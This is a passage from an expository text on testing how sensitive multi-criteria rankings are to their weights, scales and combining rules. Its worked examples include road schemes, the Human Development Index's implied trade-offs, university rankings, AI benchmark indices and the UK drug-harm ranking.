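1. Draw a random set of weights, with every combination that sums to 1 equally likely. For three attributes, mark two random points on a line of length 1 and use the lengths of the three pieces.
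2. If some of the data are uncertain, draw a plausible value for each uncertain figure.
3. Score and rank the options, and record the place of each.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which an option takes a given rank is its rank acceptability for that rank.
5. For each option, average the weights from the draws in which it came first. These are its central weights, and they describe a typical supporter.
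6. Fix the weights at an option's central weights, redraw only the data and count how often the option still comes first. This share is its confidence factor.

With 10,000 draws, a share near 45% is accurate to about one percentage point. For three attributes and exact data, we can calculate the shares without simulation, as areas of the triangle of weights.

| Scheme | First | Second | Third | Central weights (cost, injuries, time) | Value of a prevented injury | Value of a minute |
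|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.5% | 40.8% | 33.7% | 0.64, 0.24, 0.12 | £0.47m | £0.33m |
| B | 29.3% | 26.4% | 44.2% | 0.17, 0.64, 0.20 | £4.77m | £1.98m |
| C | 45.1% | 32.8% | 22.1% | 0.27, 0.19, 0.54 | £0.88m | £3.32m |

C comes first most often and last least often, but its typical supporter values taking a minute off a journey nearly four times as much as preventing a serious injury every year. Many planners would reject that trade-off, and they could not see it from the figure of 45.1%. Central weights are therefore worth publishing next to the shares, preferably as trade-offs like this one.

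The confidence factor reflects uncertainty in the data rather than in the weights. Suppose B might prevent anywhere from 4 to 16 injuries a year, with every figure equally likely, and the scales stay the same. Under B's central weights, B ranks ahead of A if it prevents at least 5.7 injuries, so its confidence factor is (16 − 5.7) ÷ 12 = 86%. A and C keep factors of 100%. *Implementing stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (Tervonen and Lahdelma, 2007) describes the factor as a measure of whether the data are accurate enough for an informed decision. A low factor suggests that the planners should improve the traffic model before they argue further about weights.

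The 1998 method reported only first places. Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, added the other ranks because the original could favour extreme options that lacked majority support. Scheme E, the balanced road, shows why this is useful. It cannot rank first under any weights, but when it is added to the other three schemes, it ranks second in 29% of the weight space, third in 63% and last in only 7%. A planner who wants a compromise that few people would hate might reasonably reconsider it.

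Lahdelma and Salminen also allow for partial information about preferences. Suppose the planner will say only that the injury swing matters most, then cost, then time. This ranking, which takes perhaps two questions to get, rules out five-sixths of the triangle. B comes first in 81% of the remaining area, up from 29% before the ranking, while A comes first in 15% and C in 4%.

### How stable the whole order is

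Some readers care about the complete list. A university in eleventh place, for example, may want to know whether different weights would have put it tenth. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) defines the stability of a ranking as the share of the weight space that produces exactly that order.

They calculate it geometrically, which is easiest to follow with two attributes. Their example has five job candidates, each scored on aptitude and experience.

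| Candidate | Aptitude | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Asudeh and colleagues draw each candidate as a line rather than a point, in what geometers call the dual space. Candidate 2, for example, becomes the line 0.83x + 0.65y = 1. A pair of weights becomes a ray from the origin. The ray meets a candidate's line closer to the origin when the candidate's weighted total is higher, so the order in which the ray crosses the lines is the ranking. Two candidates tie when the ray passes through the point where their lines cross, and they swap places as it turns past that point.

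No candidate in the table dominates another, so each of the ten pairs of candidates swaps places exactly once as the weight moves from aptitude to experience. These ten swaps divide the possible weights into 11 ranges, each with a different ranking. Measured by the angle of the weight vector, the ranking under equal weights covers 8.8% of the possible weights, and the most stable ranking covers 39%. Only candidates 2 and 5 ever come first, so a company hiring one person faces far less uncertainty than one that needs the full ranking.

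With more attributes, the lines become planes and the wedges become cones. Calculating a cone's exact size quickly becomes impractical, so Asudeh and colleagues estimate it by drawing random weights.

They applied the method to CSMetrics, a ranking of computer science departments that uses a single weight to combine the citations a department's papers have received with a prediction of future citations. As that weight runs from 0 to 1, the top 100 departments appear in 336 different orders. A hundred departments make 4,950 pairs, so the great majority of pairs never swap. The website's default weight of 0.3 on measured citations gives a ranking that fills 0.32% of the space, and 107 other rankings fill more. The most stable ranking fills 2% and comes from a weight of 0.608. Compared with the default ranking, it moves Cornell from 11th place into the top ten, replacing Toronto, and moves Northeastern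 from 40th to 35th.

They also looked at the FIFA ranking of men's national football teams, which at the time gave weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to results from the latest four years. Of the rankings produced by weights within two degrees of FIFA's own, the official ranking of the top 100 teams was not one of the 100 most stable. Tunisia ranked above Mexico in the official ranking but below it in the most stable one. Asudeh and colleagues conclude that FIFA should not trust such an unstable ranking to seed the World Cup.

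That conclusion is too strong, because exact stability counts a swap between the 98th and 99th teams as a failure, just like a change of leader. Among 100 teams, some pair is nearly always close to a tie. Exact stability also doesn't measure whether any team would move into or out of the seeded group, which is what matters for seeding.

Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, address this problem by giving credit for near matches. The user defines a distance between two rankings, and the stability of a published ranking becomes

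Σ (share of the weight space that gives ranking r) × e^(−distance from r to the published ranking).

A ranking identical to the original has a distance of 0 and gets full credit, while one at an infinite distance gets none. With equal weights the roads rank C, A, B, and this order covers 23.4% of the weight space. The order C, B, A covers 21.7%. If C, B, A gets half credit because C still ranks first, the stability of C, A, B rises from 23.4% to 34.3%. If it gets full credit, the stability is 45.1%, which is the share of the weight space in which C ranks first.

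In long lists, changing the weights can almost always alter the exact result yet leave most of the top items in place. Chen and Jagadish ranked 30 universities on eight attributes with equal weights, then with two million random sets of weights. Only ten of the two million reproduced the whole order, but at least four of the top five universities stayed in the top five in 98% of the draws. In another test, they ranked 500 universities and moved the weights only slightly away from equal. The top 100 contained exactly the same universities in just 7% of the draws, but on average it kept 98 of the original 100.

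The result depends heavily on which distance the user chooses. Over 420 test rankings, exact stability correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.28 with three versions that emphasise the top places. Some versions make almost any ranking look robust. One gave the 30 universities a stability of 0.99, but it gives even the most different order possible a credit of about 0.32, so 0.99 doesn't mean 99% agreement. A plain count, such as "98 of the 100 stay", is easier to understand and harder to misuse.

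Chen and Jagadish also warn against choosing a ranking because it is stable. Asudeh and colleagues had suggested that publishers look for stable rankings among the weights they find acceptable, partly to earn readers' trust. For CSMetrics, choosing the most stable ranking would have meant doubling the weight on measured citations only because many other weights give the same order. Stability is useful evidence about weights chosen for other reasons.

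### Changing the scales and the rule as well

Weights are only one of the choices behind a ranking. *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005) points out that developers also use judgement to select indicators, fill in missing values and choose a combining rule, and that people can use any of these choices to manipulate the result. It recommends two kinds of analysis. Uncertainty analysis varies all the choices together and records how much the ranking moves. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which choice caused the movement. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola also published the approach in a statistics journal in 2005.

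A small version for the roads uses three sets of weights, two combining rules and two sets of fixed scales. The wide scales are the planners' global ones, which run from £40m to £0 for cost, 0 to 20 for injuries and 0 to 10 for minutes. The narrow scales run from £25m to £5m, 0 to 12 and 0 to 10 respectively. The table shows the winner for each of the 12 combinations.

| Weights (cost, injuries, time) | Weighted sum, wide scales | Geometric mean, wide scales | Weighted sum, narrow scales | Geometric mean, narrow scales |
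|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | C | B | C | C |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | B | B | B | B |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | A | B | A | A |

B wins six times out of 12. To find out what decides whether B wins, write 1 for each combination in which it does and 0 for the others. The variance of these numbers is 0.25. For each choice, the part of the variance that it explains by itself is

S = variance of the averages for each setting ÷ total variance.

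The averages for the three sets of weights are 0.25, 1 and 0.25. Their variance is 0.125, so the weights explain 50% of the total variance. The combining rule and the scales each explain 11%. The remaining 28% comes from interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, C wins with equal weights, the weighted sum and the narrow scales. Changing only the rule or only the scales leaves C first, but changing both puts B first, so an analyst who tested each choice separately would conclude that neither mattered.

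Because of such interactions, analysts also calculate a total effect for each choice, which is the share of the variance that would remain on average if all the other choices were settled. Here the total effect is 67% for the weights and 33% each for the rule and the scales. A committee deciding which argument to settle first should start with the weights.

These percentages depend on which weights and rules are tested. Adding more extreme weights would usually make the weights look more influential, and adding a third rule could make the choice of rule look more influential. Part of the effect attributed to the scales also comes from a change in prices that nobody chose, as happened when scheme D widened the cost range. With equal weights, a minute is worth £4m on the wide scales and £2m on the narrow ones.

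### Whether an even draw is neutral

Methods that draw random weights usually treat all sets of weights as equally likely. This is a value judgement, even though it looks impartial, because what "equally likely" means depends on how the analyst describes the problem. The table below gives each road's share of first places under five descriptions, each of which an analyst could defend as treating the weights evenly.

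| How the analyst draws the weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination that sums to 1 is equally likely | 25.5% | 29.3% | 45.1% |
| Every direction of the ray is equally likely, as in the method of Asudeh and colleagues | 23.6% | 27.7% | 48.7% |
| Each weight comes from a separate draw between 0 and 1, then all are rescaled | 21.6% | 24.2% | 54.2% |
| As in the top row, but with injuries split into two attributes with the same scores | 18.4% | 55.9% | 25.7% |
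| As in the top row, but with scheme D in the table and local scales | 4.8% | 46.0% | 49.2% |

The first three rows differ only in how the weights are drawn. The method in the third row resembles the one Kasparian and Rolland used for the Better Life Index, and it favours C because drawing each weight separately rarely gives lopsided weights. The changes in the last two rows matter more. Splitting injuries into those in vehicles and those on foot nearly doubles B's share, because the two injury criteria together get an average weight of one half instead of one third. Adding D, which can't win, widens the cost scale and almost eliminates A's share.

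A share of the weight space is therefore neither the probability that an option is best nor the proportion of people who would choose it.

The best reply to the objection is to draw weights only from a range that somebody will defend. Asudeh and colleagues let the user specify such a range, which they call an acceptable region. In their example, a personnel officer thinks that aptitude should count about twice as much as experience and would accept any ratio within 20% of that. For the five candidates above, every ratio in this region produces the same ranking. A user can also set the region by an angle around chosen weights, or by conditions such as "experience counts no more than aptitude".

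Prices are the most natural way to set the limits for the roads. Suppose the planners agree that a reasonable value for preventing a serious injury each year is between £1.25m and £2.5m, and that a reasonable value for a minute is between £0.5m and £1.5m. If every pair of prices within these limits counts equally, B comes first in 76% of cases, A in 14% and C in 10%. C has gone from the most frequent winner to the least frequent. Equal weights fall outside the limits because they value a minute at £1.67m.

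Drawing evenly within the limits is still a choice, because the planners could draw evenly from the prices or from the weights that match them. If they draw from the weights instead of the prices, B's share is 67%. This change is much smaller than the differences in the table, and B leads either way. The result now depends mostly on the limits, which people can argue about because they are statements about money, injuries and minutes. The planners must set the limits, like the weights, before they see the results.

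The limits also let us calculate, without any draws, the most the planners could lose by choosing each road if the true prices were elsewhere in the range. The totals are straight-line functions of the prices, so the largest loss always occurs at one of the four corners of the range. It is £3.5m for B, when an injury is worth £1.25m and a minute £1.5m. For A it is £6.5m and for C £11.5m.

### What guidance asks for and what people publish

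UK guidance has long recommended this kind of testing. The Department for Communities and Local Government's manual treats sensitivity analysis as a way to settle arguments between interest groups. Trying each group's weights can show that the same two or three options always come out near the top, and that accepting the second-best loses little. The manual explains that groups tend to argue about their differences and ignore the many criteria on which they agree. It also suggests judging whether further work is worthwhile by asking whether it could change the decision.

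The manual adds that results are often very insensitive to the weights, because scores on different criteria tend to be correlated. This is reasonable to expect for a long list of mixed quality but not, as McClelland argued, for a shortlist without dominated options. An analyst should therefore test the sensitivity of each ranking instead of relying on the general claim.

For composite indices, the standard reference is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Robustness and sensitivity are the seventh of its ten steps, after weighting and well before presentation. The handbook also calls for testing the effect of filling in missing data, and suggests testing the robustness of the method that puts indicators on a common scale. In health care, *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision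 Making*, from the health economics society ISPOR, offers an eight-step checklist. The last two steps are dealing with uncertainty, and reporting and examining the findings.

Published tests are often narrower than this. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 AI language models on financial tasks by averaging nine measures, such as how efficiently a model uses its tools and whether its final answer is correct. It recalculates the ranking after dropping each measure in turn, after giving equal weight to four groups of measures, and after replacing the average with the median. The order hardly changes (the rank correlation is at least 0.974), and the same three models stay on top.

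This is more than many rankings offer, and it shows that no single measure is responsible for the result. But dropping one of nine measures only raises the weights of the others from 11% to 12.5% each, so the tests stay fairly close to equal weights. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the ranking, but GPT-5.4 gives correct final answers more often. The published scores are enough to calculate how much this could matter. If the weight on correct answers rises and the other eight measures share the rest equally, GPT-5.4 takes first place at a weight of 48%. A bank that cares mainly about correct answers might well choose a weight that high, so a sentence reporting this threshold would have been useful.

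In 2010 the US National Research Council published an assessment of more than 5,000 doctoral programmes in 62 fields that gave each programme ranges instead of a single rank, to show the uncertainty in the rankings. It used two sets of weights. One came from asking academics directly which characteristics of a programme mattered. For the other, academics rated a sample of programmes, and statisticians used regression to find weights that would reproduce the ratings. The council then recalculated the rankings 500 times, each time with a random half of the academics' answers. For each set of weights, it published the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each programme's ranks.

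Reporting two ranges of ranks was a considerable improvement on a single list. It showed which differences in rank were too small to trust, and keeping the ranges separate revealed that what academics said they valued differed from what their ratings implied. However, the ranges cover variation among academics, and a student choosing a programme may give quite different weights to factors such as funding or how long a degree takes.

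Ranges also hide how two options compare with each other. If the planners published ranges for the four roads over all possible weights, B's would be 1st to 3rd and D's 3rd to 4th. A reader could take the overlap to mean that D might beat B, but B dominates D. To prevent this misreading, a publisher can add the share of weights under which each option beats its closest rivals.

### A model report

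The planners can now publish a result that readers can check against their own values. The paragraph and table below use the weights from the planner's trade-off answers and the price limits given above.

Scheme B ranks first. We asked the planner how much cost she would accept for each benefit, and she gave £2m for preventing one serious injury a year and £1m for saving one minute on a typical journey. On scales from £20m to £10m, 2 to 10 injuries prevented and 2 to 8 minutes saved, these values give weights of 0.31 on cost, 0.50 on injuries and 0.19 on time. If we change only one value, A overtakes B when preventing an injury is worth less than £1.5m, and C overtakes B when saving a minute is worth more than £2m. Before calculating any totals, the department agreed that it could defend values from £1.25m to £2.5m for an injury and from £0.5m to £1.5m for a minute. B ranks first in 76% of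 that range, counting every pair of values equally, and elsewhere in the range it is never more than £3.5m worse than the best scheme. It also ranks first if we replace the weighted sum with a geometric mean on wider scales and convert the weights to match. We did not test errors in the forecasts of injuries or journey times, and the ranking does not show whether any of the three roads is worth building.

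| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with the stated weights | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.375 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Overtakes B when | An injury is worth less than £1.5m | – | A minute is worth more than £2m |
| Ranks first, as a share of the range the department will defend | 14% | 76% | 10% |
| Ranks first, as a share of all possible weights | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Largest shortfall behind the best scheme within the defended range | £6.5m | £3.5m | £11.5m |

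## Reading the value judgements out of a published index

Few publishers print anything like the planners' model report. Readers of a ranking usually get the scores, a list of weights and a technical note, and have to work out the trade-offs between attributes for themselves. In 2009 the Commission on the Measurement of Economic Performance and Social Progress, led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, accepted that publishers often explain their weighting procedures very openly, but objected that "their normative implications are seldom made explicit or justified" (quoted in Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013, *Ratings and rankings*). Normative implications are the value judgements that follow from the weights.

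A reader can recover most of them with the technical note and a calculator.

1. List the attributes that have no weight at all.
2. Find both ends of every scale, and the rule for combining the scores.
3. Work out the trade-off rate between each pair of attributes in natural units. If the rule is anything other than a weighted sum, do this for several options, because the rate will vary.
4. Think of somebody who could face that exchange, and ask whether she would accept it.
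5. Check which attributes actually drive the scores. If the publisher calculated the weights from data, find out what the calculation rewards.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990 as an alternative to ranking countries by income alone. The index gives equal weight to health, education and income.

### What the index leaves out and how long its scales are

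Everything other than those three has a weight of zero, including political freedom, crime and the state of the environment. Less obviously, as Fleurbaey (2018) points out in *On Human Development Indicators*, the HDI uses national averages, so it ignores inequality within a country and cannot show whether the people with the lowest incomes also have the shortest lives and the least schooling. UNDP publishes a separate index that adjusts for inequality in each dimension.

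The scales changed in 2010. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, who both worked on the index at UNDP, list the new ends.

| Attribute | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 83.2 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 13.2 years |
| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 20.6 years |
| National income per person | $163 | $108,211 |

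Income enters as a logarithm, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as going from $20,000 to $40,000. Using a logarithm is already a judgement about how much extra income matters to people who have plenty.

In 2010 UNDP also changed how it combines the scores for health, education and income. It had averaged them, and it now takes their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product.

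### What a year of life is worth

Under the plain average, one more year of life expectancy moves a country 1/63.2 of the way along the life scale. The income scale is ln(108,211 ÷ 163) = 6.50 logarithmic units long, so one more dollar moves a country with income y about 1/(6.50y) of the way along it. The two attributes have equal weights, so the trade-off rate is

value of one year of life expectancy = (6.50 ÷ 63.2) × y = 0.103y.

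Every country therefore values the year at about 10% of its average income. Under the geometric mean, the proportional change in each score is what counts, and the rate becomes

value of one year of life expectancy = y × ln(y ÷ 163) ÷ (L − 20),

where L is the country's life expectancy. Schooling cancels out. The table applies both formulas to four countries, using the incomes and life expectancies in UNDP's 2010 report.

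| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, plain average | Value of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | 47.0 | $18 | $0.50 |
| Liberia | $320 | 59.1 | $33 | $5.52 |
| Equatorial Guinea | $22,218 | 51.0 | $2,280 | $3,520 |
| Qatar | $79,426 | 76.0 | $8,170 | $8,780 |

*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) makes this calculation for every country. The HDI implicitly values an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 of annual income per person in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and around $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value is more than 17,000 times the lowest, although income per person in the richest country is only 460 times that in the poorest. A policy that raised annual income per person in Zimbabwe by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would increase the country's HDI.

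He found that the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. Under the formulas above, the new value equals the old one multiplied by the country's income score and divided by its life score, so it falls wherever the income score is lower than the life score. Equatorial Guinea and Qatar are exceptions because their income scores are higher than their life scores.

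The minimum income on the scale matters most for the poorest countries. *Augmented Human Development* records that UNDP lowered it to $100 in 2014. On the 2010 figures, that change alone would raise the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe from $0.50 to about $3.70 (ignoring that the two minimums are in dollars of different years).

By contrast, Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, argues that the new formula values extra schooling at many times what it adds to earnings. By the same algebra, another year of average adult schooling is worth y × ln(y ÷ 163) ÷ 2M, where M is the current average. For Qatar, where adults averaged 7.3 years of schooling, the extra year is worth about $33,700 per person per year, or 42% of income.

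### The reply from the index's defenders

Francisco Rodriguez, who headed research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, rejected the whole calculation in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to choose a worthwhile life, and has nothing to do with how much anybody values anything. On this reading, the gap between Zimbabwe and Qatar only reflects how little extra income adds to capabilities in a rich country.

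He also defended the geometric mean with the example of a country that has just suffered an epidemic. Such a country should care more about health than it did before, but a plain average would value a gain in health no more than before.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez could not both treat trade-off rates as irrelevant and object to the old formula for holding them constant. This seems right. Even under the capability reading, the index implies that 51 cents a year adds as much to a Zimbabwean's opportunities as another year of life, and people can judge that claim.

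The epidemic argument works in principle, but the effect is small next to that of income. If life expectancy in Zimbabwe fell from 47 to 37, the formula would raise the value of a year of life from $0.50 to $0.79. The plain average gives $18 at either life expectancy.

Fleurbaey offers a better defence, in answer to a different critic. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, finds serious defects in the post-2010 index. One is that an extra year of life now adds less to a poor country's score than to a rich country's. Fleurbaey thinks it should add less, because anyone would rather live an extra year with Italian income and schooling than with Zimbabwean, so the year does more for the person who lives it in Italy. He adds that we can still give priority to Zimbabweans because they are worse off, but in a second step, when we combine the countries' scores into a judgement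 about the world. UNDP publishes the scores without that step, and he thinks this confuses readers.

His argument compares a year in one country with a year in another. Ravallion's figure concerns an exchange within one country, and it depends on where the income scale starts. Fleurbaey mentions a common formula for lifetime well-being, which multiplies the number of years by the value of what a person consumes in each. If that value is zero at some floor, the formula implies that anyone just above the floor would give up a year of life for almost nothing, because it treats the year as barely worth living. Klugman and Kovacevic describe the HDI's minimums as such floors, below which they would not expect a society to survive. Zimbabwe's income was only $13 above the minimum, so anyone who accepts 51 cents has to believe that life on $176 a year is hardly better than no life. Few people living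 on that income would agree.

Ravallion proposed another formula, by Satya Chakravarty, that also stops strengths from fully making up for weaknesses. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. Publishing the trade-off rates would let readers see this conflict whichever formula UNDP chose.

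### Stated weight and effective importance

An attribute's effective importance, meaning how much it affects whether one country ranks above another, depends on the data as well as the weights, so a reader cannot infer it from trade-off rates alone.

Paruolo and colleagues measure it with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio:

S = variance of the average total at each level of the attribute ÷ variance of all the totals.

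S for life expectancy in the HDI is found by grouping countries by that attribute, averaging the index within each group, and measuring how much of the overall variation those averages reproduce. The planners used the same quantity to find out whether the weights, the rule or the scales decided whether B won. If the total rises in a straight line with the attribute, S equals the squared correlation between them.

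Paruolo and colleagues illustrate it with a university dean who gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose first that the three are unrelated, but publications vary seven times as much as the others. The variance of the sum is 7 + 1 + 1 = 9, so S is 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. (The paper prints 1/63 for the smaller figure, but the shares of unrelated attributes have to sum to 1.)

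The dean can fix this by giving all three the same spread. Suppose that people who teach well also tend to do more administration, with a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to both. The variance of the sum is 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. S is 1² ÷ 4.4 = 0.23 for publications and 1.7² ÷ 4.4 = 0.66 for each of the other two. A professor could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although the weights are equal.

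The 2009 HDI shows the same effect.

| Attribute | Stated weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| School and university enrolment | 11% | 0.81 |
| Income per person | 33% | 0.84 |

Enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but affected the scores just as much, because countries that do well on one attribute tend to do well on the others. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" in such cases.

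They found similar gaps between weight and influence in two 2008 university rankings. The *Times Higher Education Supplement* gave the ratio of staff to students a weight of 20% and employers' opinions 10%, but the correlation ratios, which measure influence, were 0.21 and 0.54 respectively. In the Shanghai ranking, articles listed in the main citation indexes had twice the weight of a university's performance relative to its size, but slightly less influence (0.70 against 0.76).

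A publisher might try to correct this by changing the weights until the importances match the stated ones. Paruolo and colleagues derive the weights needed, assuming straight-line relationships, and prove that only one set exists for each target. For four of the five indices they tested, including the 2009 HDI and both university rankings, some of these weights are negative, so no set of non-negative weights can produce the importances that the publishers declared.

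The dean's data show why. Suppose she considers only teaching and administration, and wants administration to matter a quarter as much as teaching. Even if she gives administration no weight, so that the total is the teaching score, administration still has a squared correlation of 0.7² = 0.49 with the total. The same problem arises in the HDI, where the correlations between the four attributes are all at least 0.70. Enrolment must therefore have an importance of at least 0.49 under any weights of zero or more. Life expectancy can't have an importance above 1, so enrolment can't be only a third as important as life expectancy, which is the ratio the stated weights suggest.

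Paruolo and colleagues advise publishers to stop describing weights as importance and to report the correlation ratios beside them. This is good advice, but it would often be a mistake to choose weights that make the correlation ratios match the intended importance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the dean could make all three attributes equally important by this measure with weights of 0.46 for publications and 0.27 for each of the others. A point for publications would then be worth 1.7 points for teaching, only because good teachers tend to be good administrators. This trade-off would change if she hired different people.

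The correlation ratio also ignores direction. When the three roads are ranked with equal weights, the injury score has an S of 0.66, which looks influential, but the correlation is negative and the safest road comes last.

An index can pass this test and still imply trade-offs that few people would accept. The 2010 HDI is the most balanced index in the study, with correlation ratios between 0.84 and 0.90 for its three equally weighted attributes, yet its formula implies that a year of life in Zimbabwe is worth 51 cents.

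### Weights calculated from data

Some publishers calculate weights from the table of scores instead of asking anyone for them, and often call the results objective. The calculation is repeatable, but each method gives more weight to attributes that show a particular pattern in the data, and someone has to decide that the pattern justifies the extra weight.

**Principal component analysis** chooses the weights that spread the totals out as much as possible. The squares of the weights must sum to a fixed number, because otherwise the spread could grow without limit. The method gives more weight to attributes that move together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development used it for an index of product market regulation and later changed to a simpler method. Paruolo and colleagues note that the resulting weights are hard to interpret and have no connection with the values the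 index is supposed to reflect.

**CRITIC** (criteria importance through intercriteria correlation) does nearly the reverse. The weight of each attribute is proportional to

σ × Σ (1 − r),

where σ is the standard deviation of its scores and r is its correlation with each of the other attributes. An attribute gets more weight if options differ a lot on it and if it is unrelated to the rest.

Here is what the two methods do with the dean's second set of data, in which all three attributes have the same spread.

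| Method | Publications | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Principal component analysis | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| CRITIC | 43% | 28% | 28% |

One method gives research no weight because it is unrelated to the other attributes, and CRITIC gives it the most weight for the same reason. CRITIC would give as much weight to a column of random numbers with the same spread, because those numbers would also be unrelated to the other attributes.

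**Entropy weighting** ignores correlations and looks at how unevenly the options share out the total on each attribute. If p is each option's share of the total for an attribute and n is the number of options, the attribute's weight is proportional to

1 + (Σ p ln p) ÷ ln n,

which is 0 when all the options score the same. On the planners' wide scales, the three roads have cost scores of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.65, which are fairly close together. Entropy weighting therefore gives cost a weight of 3.5%, injuries 51.5% and time 45%. A prevented injury is then worth about £30m and a minute about £52m, compared with £2m and £4m under equal weights. The method treats money as nearly irrelevant because these three schemes happen to cost similar fractions of a £40m scale.

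Differences between options are a good reason to look closely at an attribute, and swing weighting takes them into account too. But swing weights also depend on how much somebody cares about those differences, and these formulas don't include that judgement.

**"Benefit of the doubt" weighting** scores each option with the weights that suit it best. A linear programme finds the weights, all zero or more, that make the option's total as large as possible, provided no option in the table scores above 1 with the same weights. Roads A, B and C each score exactly 1, because each has some set of weights that puts it first. Scheme E, the balanced road that no weights can put first, scores 0.83.

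Giving each country the weights that favour it most is diplomatically attractive, since no country can complain that its weights are unfair to it. But the method implicitly assumes that a country cares most about what it does well. A government that has neglected its hospitals gets a low weight on health, even though its citizens may rate health highest. Because the weights differ between countries, their totals also can't be compared as amounts of the same thing.

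### CRITIC applied to AI benchmarks

A recent index shows how much judgement can remain after a formula sets the weights. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 158 tests of AI models by how useful the tests still are, using scores from the technical reports of 117 models. It scores each test on discrimination (how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones), anti-saturation (how far current models are from the maximum score) and impact (how many models, especially capable ones, have a reported result). The CRITIC formula weights these at 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%. The paper presents this automatic weighting as part of a protocol to "eliminate subjective bias".

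The weights on the three attributes are so close to equal that they can have little effect, and most of the value judgements are in other choices. Within anti-saturation, the researchers put 80% of the weight on how hard a test is now and 20% on how hard it will probably be in 30 days, a split they set by hand. They also chose the three attributes, and removing any one of them moves the tests by 11 to 16 places on average.

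A technical setting also changes the weights. When scoring discrimination, Zhu and colleagues ignore gaps between models that are smaller than 2% of a test's range of scores. When they varied this cut-off from 1.5% to 5%, the weight on discrimination rose from 32% to 39%, although nobody had decided that separating models mattered more. The ranking stayed similar, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with the original.

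The most contestable judgement is that impact should count for nearly a third of the total score. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ranks first with 0.685, and SWE-Lancer, which tests models on freelance software jobs, ranks second with 0.599. SWE-Lancer is far better at separating models (0.998 against 0.661) and nearly as far from saturation, but its impact score is lower because few capable models have a reported result on it. If the weight on impact fell below 20%, with the other two weights kept in the same proportion to each other, SWE-Lancer would overtake Humanity's Last Exam. A researcher looking for a neglected but informative test has good reason to give impact less weight. Developers determine the impact score by choosing which results to publish, much as visitors to LMArena determine its mix of topics through their prompts.

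Stability is no reason to choose a set of weights, as Chen and Jagadish warned, but Zhu and colleagues support CRITIC on the grounds that its rankings are more stable than those from equal weights. In their own figures, CRITIC is slightly more stable when the scores contain random noise, but equal weights matched the original order slightly better when they removed 30% or more of the models at random (a rank correlation of 0.930 against 0.926 with 60% removed).

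They also calculate the weights on scores stretched to run from 0 to 1 but, as the published totals show, apply them to the original scores. The effect here is probably small, but a weight calculated for one range does not suit another, even if a formula produced it.

### The British ranking of drug harms

In the drug-harm rankings, by contrast, the panel stated its own weights. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reports a one-day workshop at which members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm. Nine were harms to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven were harms to other people, such as crime and damage to families. The most harmful drug on each criterion scored 100, and a score of 0 meant no harm.

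The panel used swing weighting, comparing the swings from no harm to the most harmful drug. Harms to others received 54% of the total weight and harms to users 46%. The largest single weights were for economic cost (12.8%), injury to others (11.5%) and crime (10.2%). The table gives the weighted scores of the top three drugs.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
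| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol's first place attracted most of the attention, and other parts of that result are weaker than the weights. Readers can calculate from the published scores that the share of the weight given to harms to users would have to rise from 46% to about 69% before crack overtook alcohol.

The first two steps of the procedure raise further questions. The panel scored harms and left out benefits, as Nutt and colleagues acknowledge, so the ranking can't show which drugs do more harm than good. Several of the scales also measure harm to the whole country. Economic cost, for example, covers health care, policing and lost work, and alcohol scores high partly because so many people drink. These scales suit a finance minister deciding where to spend money on prevention. The first column, where alcohol comes last of the three, is more useful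 to someone wondering which drug is most dangerous to try. Economic cost also overlaps with crime, which is a separate criterion.

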